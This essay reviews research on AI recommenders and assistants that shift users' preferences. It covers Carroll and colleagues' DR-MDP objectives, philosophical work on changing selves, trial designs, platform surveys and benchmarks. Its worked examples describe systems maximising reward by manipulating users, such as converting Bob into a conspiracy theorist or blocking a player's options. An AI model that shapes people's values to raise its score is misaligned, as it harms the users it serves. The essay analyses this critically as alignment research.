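Both the penalty for preference shifts and path-specific objectives require designers to decide beforehand whose preferences matter. Carroll and colleagues examined that decision in 2024, using their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP).

### A decision process with several reward functions

A DR-MDP keeps the states S and the actions A of an ordinary MDP. It adds one part and changes two others:

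- Θ (capital theta) is the set of states the user's mind can be in. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- T, the transition rule, now covers the user too. Given the current state s, the current θ and an action, it gives the probability of each next s and next θ, so an action can change the user as well as her history.
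- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ, in place of a single function.

For the invented user, Θ consists of her January tastes (documentaries 6, clips 2) and her June tastes (documentaries 3, clips 7). Either set of tastes can be used to score any item in any month.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state because methods that learn rewards from behaviour can't cleanly separate a preference from a mood or a mistaken belief. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, but it is debatable whether her preferences have changed. Their examples assume that the designer knows every reward function and how the user moves between them. No platform knows this, but assuming it shows which difficulties would remain even if one did.

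A policy π is optimal with respect to one θ if it has the highest expected total by that θ's reward function:

EU_θ(π) = E[ R_θ at step 1 + R_θ at step 2 + … + R_θ at step H ]

H is the number of steps, and the same θ scores all of them. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the user could reach under some policy. The invented user's case is ambiguous because a feed of documentaries is best by her January tastes and a feed of clips is best by her June tastes. If her June values had been 5 for documentaries and 4 for clips, documentaries would have been best by both, and nobody would have had to choose between the two tastes.

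### Bob and the poet

In the main example, an AI assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The reward at each step depends on whether it is judged by Bob with his original outlook or by Bob as a conspiracy theorist.

| | Assistant shows conspiracy theories | Assistant does nothing |
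|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original preferences | −100 | 10 |
| By his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, which is roughly how a recommender trained on clicks is scored. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences. Each later one scores 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, while doing nothing would have scored 10, 20 and 30. If there are three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

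Bob would not give that policy a score of 100 either before or after his preferences change. Three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300 by his original preferences and 300 by his new ones. The 100 comes from scoring one step by his original preferences and the other two by his new ones.

An obvious fix is to score every outcome by Bob's initial preferences. Doing nothing then scores 30 over three steps and influencing him scores −300, so the assistant leaves him alone. But this rule fails for Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. Under this rule, his assistant should motivate him to become a poet, even though he would hate being one.

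By Derek's initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as the assistant runs. Once he is a poet, though, each step is worth −10 by his new preferences, so a hundred steps total −1,000. The designer chose to score by initial preferences so that the assistant would gain nothing by changing Derek, but the policy changes him anyway because living the life he wanted changes his outlook. Scoring each step by his preferences at the time gives the better answer here, which is to leave him alone, although the same rule failed in Bob's case.

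Serving a user's initial preferences can also give a system a reason to stop those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooperative cooking game in which a robot helps a human player, who can put onions in pots or deliver soups on plates. Players come to prefer whichever job they do. If the player starts out liking only the plates, a robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to block her from the onions, because she might come to like them. A robot that serves her preferences at each moment would instead block the plates, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes onions collects more reward.

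### Why adding preferences to the state does not remove the choice

Designers who include the user's tastes in the state usually score each step by her preferences at that moment, the rule that led the recommender to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If a clip changes her tastes within a single step, the designer still has to choose whether to score it by her tastes before or after the change. A January clip could earn 2 by her earlier tastes or 7 by her later ones.

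Carroll and colleagues also prove that any rule for scoring a whole history can be written as an ordinary reward function. The designer includes the full history in the state, sets the reward to zero until the last step, and then makes it equal to the history's score. An MDP can therefore express any such rule, but it doesn't help anyone choose one.

Defenders of scoring by the moment might say that if the numbers for Bob are right, he really does gain more than he loses, but this assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other and that scores can be added up over time. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. A defender might add that the original Bob would have given the idea −10,000 if he truly hated it. But then the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score in reply, and the two could keep raising the stakes indefinitely.

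Another of their examples makes the scale problem clearer. A user gives 5 to a step in which the system does nothing and 0 to a step in which it influences her. Once influenced, she gives everything 20 points more, so the scores become 25 and 20. Both versions of her prefer to be left alone by the same margin. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, whereas influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Adding up the scores she gives at each step therefore favors influencing her, even though both versions of her prefer otherwise, because influence raises all her later scores.

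A designer can know a user's exact rewards and transitions and still not know what to do. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her, or do nothing. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, while energised Diana wants them even for times when she is tired. Diana's rewards and transitions are exactly the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on these must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people who think it wrong to convert Bob would think it fine to nudge Diana. A designer could add information to the model to tell them apart. This is easy with two characters but harder for a social media feed, which influences hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties all at once.

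### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing a policy.

| Objective | Whose preferences score what | Reason for it | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's preferences at each step score that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | Her preferences at the end score every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Bob again, even with only one step |
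| Initial | Her preferences at the start score every step | A change in the user can't raise her score | Derek becomes a miserable poet |
| Natural-shift | The preferences she would have had if the system did nothing score each step | People change anyway | Derek, who would have kept his ambition |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | It rules out influence | A tutor may not awaken a new interest |
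| Myopic | Her current preferences score the next step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change her | Clickbait that costs the user her trust |
| Privileged | One set chosen by the designers scores every step | If one set is right, use it | Someone has to pick it, and picking Derek's ambition makes him a poet |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | No version of her loses | Diana stays on the couch |

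The final objective is the most tempting one for a platform that no longer trusts clicks, since a survey at the end of the month asking whether the time was well spent comes close to it. With Bob, one act of influence scores 100 by the preferences he ends up with, while doing nothing scores 10, so the objective favors influencing him from the first step. With Derek, the best policy under this objective encourages him to write poetry at every step except the last and then stops. Presumably he then regains his old ambition and looks back with approval on years that he hated.

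A natural way to defend the privileged objective is to base it on the preferences people would have if they were better informed and thinking clearly. Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952) uses the judgments of someone who knows everything, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues count both as privileged objectives based on preferences that nobody could actually have, so no platform could learn them by asking people. A designer would have to guess, and the guess would probably be close to the designer's own opinions.

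ParetoUD is one of the two objectives they propose. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means that EU_θ(π) is at least as high as EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the user could reach. "Pareto" means that, among the policies that pass this test, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any θ without making it worse for another. The rule never compares one θ's points with another's, so it avoids the scale problem. It also allows some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the assistant talk Taylor into either career.

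By Bob's original preferences, each step of showing him conspiracy theories is worth 110 less than inaction, so any policy that ever shows him one fails the test, however much he would like it once his preferences had changed. Inaction always passes because the test compares each policy with inaction, and here it is the only policy that passes. The numbers are the same for Diana, so under this test her trainer may never nudge her.

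The test includes every θ that some policy could produce, whether or not anyone intends to produce it. If a feed could convince a user that the Earth is flat, the preferences that user would then have could rule out showing astronomy videos. A more persuasive system can produce more values of θ, so the test permits fewer policies. This caution may be sensible, but it would make ParetoUD nearly useless for a general-purpose feed. The result also depends on what counts as inaction, which is as unclear here as it was for the safe shifts. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

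Carroll and colleagues tried all eight objectives on five small examples and marked the policies they judged clearly undesirable. Only constrained real-time and ParetoUD produced no such policies, and under both the assistant did nothing for Bob, Derek and Diana. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. However, a friend usually knows whether the person's situation is more like Bob's or Diana's.

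### Philosophers on earlier and later selves

People face this problem in their own lives whenever a decision will change what they care about. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the best-known modern treatment. Under his present-aim theory, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a rational person acts on her present aims and gives no special weight to her future ones. Under his self-interest theory, she should do what will be best for her in the long run, even against her present desires. Parfit doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, because every judgement is made at some particular moment.

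The present-aim theory resembles the initial objective. Its difficulty is that the person's later self, who is in a sense somebody else, has to live with the result. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at the age of ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. The self-interest theory takes ninety-year-old Erik into account, but applying it requires a judge of what is best in the long run, and the available judges are Erik at various ages, who may want different things. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues couldn't match the self-interest theory to any one of their objectives.

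A separate question is whether past desires should count. Parfit considered someone who had always wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind, and Pettigrew has a similar case. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band but no longer wants to at all. On the same day, she is invited to join one and offered a place to study physics. If every year of wanting counted equally, a decade of wanting to play music would outweigh her first few months of wanting to do physics. That seems wrong to most people, I suspect because they think a desire stops counting once the person has given it up. But if a recommender ignores every desire the user has given up, nothing in its objective counts against causing the user to give one up.

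L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some choices can't be made rationally in the usual way. Before becoming a parent, a person can't know what it will be like or how it will change what she values, so she can't assign the values she would need to calculate which choice is better. One reply, which Pettigrew calls fine-graining, is to treat future values like any other unknown. The person could find out how many people like her came to prefer evenings with a child to evenings with friends, and weigh each possibility by its probability. Paul answers that a choice made this way isn't authentic, because it rests on other people's reactions instead of her own.

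A platform has records of millions of people who went through the same change, so it could make the forecast that Paul says an individual can't make from her own perspective. But the authenticity objection applies even more strongly to a company that makes the choice for a user because people like her didn't mind it.

Pettigrew wrote his book after years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change his values to suit that life. His solution is to treat himself as what he later described as a collective, made up of selves with different values. He takes a weighted sum of the values that his past, present and future selves place on each outcome, then combines these sums with his current beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

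His example of Aneri shows how this differs from adding up scores by the moment. She can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or a police officer, which would frustrate them. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. With invented numbers, conservation is worth 7 to her throughout, and police work is worth 3 by her present values and 7.5 by the values it would give her. Over a long career, adding up scores by the moment favours police work. If her present self gets a weight of w and her future self gets the rest, police work scores 3w + 7.5(1 − w), which is more than 7 only if w is below about 0.11. Even a modest weight on her present self therefore stops a small gain from justifying the change.

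The choice of weights can reverse the ranking, however. For the user with January and June tastes, a weight of 0.6 on January gives documentaries 4.8 and clips 4.0, and a weight of 0.4 gives documentaries 4.2 and clips 5.0. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the rational part of the theory requires only that the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew does suggest reasonable weights, with more for selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, through shared memories and similar values, and some for past selves whose sacrifices now benefit the person.

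Burri tests the first suggestion on a pension scheme that would irrevocably give a tenth of Fernando's pension to charity. Fernando wants this now, but after retiring he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness favours his present self, so he should sign up. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should lock in the portraits, though it seems at least as reasonable for her to defer to her more generous later self. The theory can accommodate this with a rule that gives morally better preferences more weight, but then the result depends on the moral judgement rather than on closeness.

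Closeness is also a poor safeguard against a recommender that changes its user gradually. If a feed changes someone by a tenth of a point a month, each month's user is very close to the last, but the January self is further away each time the system recalculates the weights. Carroll and colleagues note that recalculating weights at each decision can also produce inconsistent plans. A user could follow the rule correctly and still favour documentaries in January and clips in June.

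### Wishes about one's own wants

The DR-MDP does not directly represent meta-preferences, the preferences about one's own preferences that Ashton and Franklin want systems to consult. Its reward functions score actions and their results, so Bob's horror of becoming a conspiracy theorist appears only as a low score for being shown conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also score the change from one θ to another.

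One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, shows what this would add. He values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. Suppose he gives a serious film 8 and a comedy 3, and watching eight comedies would make him more like Gail. By his present preferences for films alone, eight comedies score 40 points less than eight serious films, so he should never watch one. If he also places 50 points on becoming more like Gail, the comedies score 10 points more. A recommender could learn that he wants to change only by asking him, because his clicks would all be on serious films.

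A recommender could change meta-preferences too, so it matters whether they change together with ordinary preferences. A smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes can serve as a standard because it has stayed the same for years, whatever happened to the craving. Bob's wish doesn't survive his conversion, since he dreads the change beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George argued in 2001 that meta-preferences can ground judgements of welfare as long as they don't change together with ordinary preferences, and that most changes are to ordinary preferences.

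Whether this holds for recommenders is an open question. The experiments on X and Spotify didn't measure what people wished they cared about. *Constructive Alignment* gives some support to Ashton and Franklin's view that meta-preferences are fairly stable. It divides preferences into layers, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and cites surveys in which values persist across societies. But in its account every layer changes, and it cites research finding that making a choice alters people's later preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Most people have probably never considered how much they would like to enjoy short clips, so their wishes on the subject may be weak enough to change in the same way.

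The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In a well-known experiment, people preferred a medical treatment when researchers described its results in terms of survival rather than deaths, though the odds were the same. A platform that asks "Would you like to discover new interests?" will get more enthusiastic answers than one that asks "May we change your tastes?" Recording a user's wishes before she joins, and asking again a year later, would at least show whether they had changed. If they had, someone would still have to decide which year's wishes to follow.

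### Respect for the present choice

Weighing a person's preferences at different times against each other can look like an excuse for ignoring what they are asking for now. Carroll and colleagues open with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An adult who asks for a burger is normally entitled to one, and a company that refuses on behalf of her earlier self is acting like a parent. The same goes for Diana, who may have good reasons, unknown to her trainer, to stay on the couch.

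No one has a better claim than the user to decide which of their preferences should count, since the user will live with the decision. The user's future selves can't yet object or explain what they want. Companies are badly placed to decide which preferences are the user's real ones, because they profit more from some than from others.

But Alice's first instruction was also a present choice when she made it, and she meant it to bind her later. Respecting present choices can't mean disregarding every commitment, because people often want help keeping the commitments they make. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who set rules for themselves and rely on others to enforce them. Perhaps Alice should be able to cancel her rule, but only after a day's delay. This would protect her from an impulse while still letting her cancel the rule once she had thought about it.

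The case for counting a user's present choice is weakest when the system helped produce that choice. If Alice's assistant has learned to earn high ratings by soothing her worries about her health, it is partly responsible for her fast food order. Refusing the order would still be paternalistic, but the designers can separate the orders the assistant obeys from the score that trains it, so that it fetches the food without having been rewarded for making her want it.

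### How a preference came about

Suppose two people with the same preferences both come to prefer clips to documentaries. One changes because a friend explains the jokes in the clips until she can follow them, and the other because her feed quietly drops documentaries until she stops missing them. Their reward functions are still identical, so any rule based only on their preferences before and after the change must treat them the same, but many people would say that only the second was wronged.

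*Constructive Alignment* argues that designers should govern how a system influences the formation of preferences instead of trying to satisfy the ones people have. It considers a change in preferences good if the person endorses it on reflection, it rests on accurate beliefs, and it stays within limits on manipulation. Deliberate influence can meet these conditions, for example when schools try to teach fairness and tolerance or public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Medical ethics already judges preferences by their origins, because a patient's consent doesn't count if it came from coercion or certain kinds of illness.

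A person's approval afterwards is a poor test of the process that changed her preferences. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges herself better off. Bob's conversion would pass this test. Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows that approval can mislead even without manipulation. She carries a virus that would very probably give a child conceived now an aggressive cancer at around forty, and in three months the danger will have passed. If she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having had it to having had any other, so she will be glad of a choice she had strong reason not to make. In 2022 Pettigrew suggested requiring people to approve of a nudge both before and after it, and Carroll and colleagues describe their test of unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of his. Bob's conversion fails the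 stricter test, but so would many changes that people resisted at first and are right to be glad of.

A DR-MDP can account for how a user's preferences changed. Its most general objectives score whole histories, including every action the system took, so a designer could give a lower score to a history in which the feed withheld documentaries. The designer would still have to specify which processes are bad, and this is harder for recommenders than for salesmen or propagandists. Each clip may be honest and the user may be free to close the app, so a bad process may have no single step that looks wrong.

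## Measuring a gap when the objective moves

The gap formula needs one reward function for both policies, so designers can't calculate a single gap for a user whose preferences change until they decide which preferences count. They can still calculate a separate gap for each set of preferences that might count. The results fit in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each set of preferences.

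In 2022, Carroll and colleagues published the numbers for such a table, from the simulation they used to test their penalty. The table below compares the two recommenders they trained without the penalty. Natural-shift preferences are the ones users would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural-shift preferences |
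|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon minus myopic | +1.78 | −2.07 | −3.10 |

The long-horizon recommender is better by users' current preferences and worse by the other two sets. Chance doesn't explain this, because the standard error of every average is below 0.1, which makes each difference more than twelve times its own standard error. Missing data doesn't explain it either, because Carroll and colleagues calculated these scores with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences change, which no platform has. Better records would make each number more precise, but a designer would still have to choose which column to use.

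### Scoring both feeds by the same preferences

Subtracting one score from the other in the current-preferences column breaks the rule that both must use the same reward function. The 7.49 uses the preferences that the long-horizon recommender produced, and the 5.71 uses those that the myopic one produced. The other two columns don't have this problem, because initial preferences and natural-shift preferences are the same whichever recommender a user gets.

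An invented trial shows how much this matters. Everyone starts by valuing documentaries at 6 and clips at 2. People who get the recommender watch 20 documentaries and 80 clips, and end up valuing documentaries at 3 and clips at 7. People who get a random feed watch 50 of each, and end up valuing documentaries at 5 and clips at 3. We can score what each group watched by the starting preferences and by each group's final preferences.

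| What people watched | By initial preferences | By preferences after the random feed | By preferences after the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender group: 20 documentaries, 80 clips | 280 | 340 | 620 |
| Random-feed group: 50 documentaries, 50 clips | 400 | 400 | 500 |
| Recommender minus random feed | −120 | −60 | +120 |

If we score each group by its own final preferences, the recommender gets 620 and the random feed gets 400, a lead of 220 that is larger than the difference in any column. By the recommender group's preferences, 120 of the 220 comes from what people watched. The other 100 comes from the change in taste, because people who have come to like clips also give the random feed's videos a higher score. By the random-feed group's preferences, the recommender's videos score 60 lower than the random feed's, and the change in taste accounts for 280.

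The 1.78 in the simulation mixes the two effects in the same way. To separate them, we would need to score the myopic recommender's choices by the preferences that the long-horizon one produced, and vice versa.

### What can be claimed

If one policy beats another under every set of preferences used to score them, nobody has to decide whose preferences count before choosing between them. Carroll and colleagues trained four recommenders in simulation, myopic and long-horizon, each with and without the penalty, and only one of the six possible pairs has a winner under every set of preferences. The myopic recommender with the penalty beat the myopic one without it by current preferences (6.20 against 5.71), by initial preferences (3.61 against 1.99) and by natural-shift preferences (3.10 against 2.01). The penalty could raise engagement because a myopic recommender doesn't maximise total engagement,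 so one trained on a different objective can end up with a higher total.

For the other five pairs, an honest report would give a range. The long-horizon recommender without the penalty is somewhere between 3.10 worse and 1.78 better than the myopic one. A designer can also calculate how much weight would tip the balance. If current preferences get a weight of w and initial preferences get the rest, the difference is

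1.78w − 2.07(1 − w)

which is positive only if w is above about 0.54. With natural-shift preferences in place of the initial ones, w has to be above about 0.64. People who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree on whether current preferences deserve more than half.

The range covers only the columns that someone thought to include. A designer could widen it by adding the preferences that a very persuasive feed might produce, and the same problem makes ParetoUD so cautious.

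The table should also give a separate figure for how far preferences moved. By Carroll and colleagues' measure, D, the long-horizon recommender's users moved 7.57 from their initial preferences and the myopic one's moved 3.72. But D covers only the items people chose, so a trial should also report the change in how much people value a fixed set of items. In the invented trial, the recommender lowered the value people placed on documentaries by 2 and raised the value they placed on clips by 4, compared with the random feed.

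Sometimes the table reduces to the ordinary gap. If no policy changes what people want, as in the traffic simulation, all the columns are identical. The difference between policies is also the same in every column if a change in the user adds the same amount to her score for everything. For example, the earlier user gives every step 20 more points once the system has influenced her. Over three steps, leaving her alone beats constant influence by 15 points, whether we use her preferences from before or after the influence.

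To choose a policy, it is enough for the same one to be best in every column. This is true in the cases that Carroll and colleagues called unambiguous in 2024, though the size of the best policy's lead can still differ between columns. For example, if the June values are 5 for documentaries and 4 for clips, a feed of 100 documentaries would beat one of 100 clips by 400 points under the user's January preferences and by 100 points under her June ones.

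### A protocol for real users

A platform or an outside team could fill in the table for real people with a trial in five steps.

| Step | What it is for | Main cost | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people rate and choose from a fixed menu before they first use the system | Initial preferences | Finding people who have never used it | New users are unusual, and other apps have already affected their tastes |
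| Randomly give some of them a substitute for the recommender | Natural-shift preferences | Lost use, and payments to keep people in the trial | The result depends on the substitute |
| Give everyone the same menu at the end | The preferences each feed produced | A worse product while the menu runs | The menu can't include everything, and people may use the rating scale differently by then |
| Repeat the menu months later | Whether the change lasted | Another round of payments, and more dropouts | Whatever people used in between |
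| Ask people what they think of how they changed | Whether they endorse it | A few minutes per person | The change may have altered their standards |

The first step is expensive for outsiders. As a rule of thumb, each group needs 16 people divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.12, which Gauthier and colleagues found on X, that is about 1,100 people per group, or 3,300 for a recommender and two substitutes. YouGov contacted 13,265 people for their study, of whom 3,434 didn't use X enough to qualify. About half of the rest finished. At that rate, the trial would need to start with about 6,500 eligible people. If only one in twenty people has never used the app, a polling company would need to contact about 130,000. A platform could instead ask the questions during sign-up.

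The answers to the first menu might also be poor. Someone who has never watched short clips can only guess whether she would like them, so she should watch a few before rating them. The questions may make people think harder about their viewing than they otherwise would. Skipping the first menu for a random quarter of each group would show whether answering it affected the others.

No substitute for the recommender is neutral. A random feed will drive many people away. A chronological feed needs a list of followed accounts, which new users don't have, and suggesting accounts to them is a recommendation. A list of the most popular videos depends on what the recommender has made popular. People who get no app will probably use a competitor's. In the invented trial, clips went from 2 to 7 with the recommender and from 2 to 3 with the random feed, so the induced shift is 4. If people with no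 app had stayed at 2, the shift would be 5. If people who saw the most popular videos had ended at 5, it would be 2. I think the best a trial can do is use at least two substitutes and report each in its own column.

All of these substitutes also draw on videos and posts made by people who have learned what the recommender rewards. Only a trial that switched the recommender off for everyone in a country could remove this effect, and few companies would agree to do that in enough countries for a useful comparison.

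The trial can't show what a particular person would have wanted without the recommender, because nobody can use two feeds at once. The closest estimate is the average for people in the comparison group who gave the same answers at the start. That average hides opposite changes that cancel out, so the report should also give the spread.

People's preferences change a lot even without a feed, as a study in *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Seven times over thirteen weeks, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences, such as food and work style, on a seven-point scale. At each survey, they also described something new they planned to do and rated six preferences that it might affect. For 17.5% of the 470 planned events that went ahead and had complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points by the next survey, two weeks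 later. Some of those moves may be careless answers, or changes that would have happened anyway. Without a comparison group, a platform would attribute all of them to its feed.

The final step needs care because people who have changed may approve of the change only because they have changed, like Bob in the conspiracy example. Researchers could show each person her initial ratings, so she doesn't have to rely on memory, and ask whether she is glad of the difference. They could then describe the same change to the comparison group, who started with similar tastes but didn't go through it, and ask what they think of it. If the people who changed approve and the comparison group doesn't, the report should include both answers. Before a recommender trial begins, researchers could ask participants to predict their later ratings, as participants in Li and colleagues' panel did, and also to say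 what they hope those ratings will be.

### Surveys and holdout groups

Some platforms already ask users what they think of their recommendations. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey shown to randomly chosen users of Facebook's short-video feed. They rate how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. Engineers reduce the answers to two categories and train a small model to predict them for everyone else, using the main ranking model's predictions as input. Videos then move up or down the ranking according to their predicted match. YouTube has described a similar system, in which some viewers rate videos from one to five stars and a model estimates how the others would have rated them.

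According to the surveys, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's previous rules identified as matching someone's interests actually did, and the new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta weights the survey answers to correct for people who don't respond.

The survey measures current preferences better than clicks do. But each half of the test rated its own feed by its present tastes, which is how the recommender in the invented trial got its lead of 220. If the new ranking had led some users to like what it showed them, their ratings would have risen, and the test would have counted this as better matching. Meta could check for this by showing both halves the same randomly chosen videos afterwards and asking the same question. It could not check whether people's tastes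 had drifted since before they joined, unless it had asked them then. Meta also counts improved retention as a sign of success, but retention could rise either because the feed matched people's tastes better or because it changed them.

Platforms also keep holdout groups, random sets of users who stay on an older version of a product or go without a feature for months or years. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left a random group of accounts on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study of feeds from that introduction, which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content. A holdout like this already provides most of what the second step of the protocol needs. Companies mainly use holdouts to measure a feature's effect on engagement and revenue. To fill in the table, they would also have to give both groups the same menu and record what people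 wanted at the start.

### An audit that kept the preferences the same

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares two sets of tweets for the same users, which avoids the problem of comparing two groups with different tastes. The researchers, who worked outside Twitter, studied 806 users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

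Each user judged both feeds on the same day, so the difference is an ordinary gap, measured by that user's preferences that day. Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets the ranked feed does better by time spent and worse by stated preferences, even at a single moment.

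Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, keeping the ten that each person rated highest out of roughly 20. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets from the other political side, and almost all of the fall in hostility from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Following users' present preferences more closely could therefore make their views more one-sided over time, though the audit didn't track anyone long enough to find out. When the team broke ties by favouring tweets without hostility towards the other side, instead of at random, the simulated feed contained far less of that hostility and no more material from the reader's own side.

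The audit measures only present preferences, and only for people who already used Twitter at least a few times a week. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may also have influenced the chronological feed, because users may have found many of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed. The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general.

Surveying the same people about the same tweets a year later could show whether their answers had changed. The tweets would need to be about lasting topics, since old news becomes less interesting even if people's tastes stay the same. To attribute any change to the algorithm, the researchers would also have to assign feeds at random during that year.

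### What researchers can get from platforms

Audits like this depend on volunteers who install software. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives researchers another way to get data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026), qualified researchers have had a right to publicly visible data since 2023. Since October 2025 they have also been able to apply for non-public data through national regulators. This can include what individual users saw and the results of a platform's algorithm tests, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, a report on a November 2026 meeting in Paris.

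Those records would be very useful because they show what each person saw, which determines the rows of the table, and include the platform's past tests with random assignment. But they contain no ratings from before someone joined and no answers to a common menu, so researchers would have to survey users and, with their permission, match the answers to the platform's records. Researchers also have to show that their work helps to detect or understand "systemic risks", such as harm to public debate or to children's mental health. A study of adults shifting from documentaries to clips might not qualify.

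Progress has been slow. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decides most requests for non-public data. According to the law firm Matheson's 2026 *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, the regulator had not yet used its power to make a platform hand over data and had reportedly rejected one application.

Even public data can be hard to get. The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over researchers' access to such data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise of free access, but *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) points out that researchers will have to apply to find out whether X keeps it. Even with access, public posts and likes don't show what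 a person saw and ignored.

The law also requires platforms to publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, which outside auditors review. These wouldn't fill the gap because, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, the documents compare companies with the risks the law lists and don't address whether users are safe.

### Tracking a change and causing one

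Several new benchmarks for AI assistants involve users whose preferences change. One is HorizonBench, which Li and colleagues built alongside their panel. A program generates a user with a set of preferences and six months of her conversations with an assistant, about 4,300 turns on average. Occasionally a life event changes some of her preferences, and she mentions the event without saying what she now prefers. In one example, a woman who likes to discuss philosophy by question and answer becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. The model under test then chooses among five replies to her next question. If her preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits her old preference.

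Li and colleagues ran 25 models on 4,245 such questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and all 25 picked the outdated reply more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly over the wrong answers. The scores understate the models' ability, because the team kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. On a separate test of 200 questions, with only the relevant conversations shown, GPT-6 Astra got 27.0% right and Gemini 4 Argon got 58.0%. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points respectively, so the models' main difficulty was working out the new preference from the event.

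HorizonBench measures how well a model tracks preference changes that the benchmark's own program generates. A user's new preferences depend on her old ones and on the life event, not on anything the assistant writes. In a DR-MDP, by contrast, the system's actions can change the user's preferences. Every assistant in HorizonBench therefore faces the same user with the same preference history. Her current preferences are always her natural-shift preferences, so the difference between the two is zero whatever the assistant does. An assistant that would flatter a real user into new opinions is not penalized. Li and colleagues also score every reply by the user's latest preferences, so they have already chosen current preferences as the standard. Judging by their descriptions, other 2026 benchmarks, such as PERMA, Memora and STALE, also test whether a model keeps up with a user.

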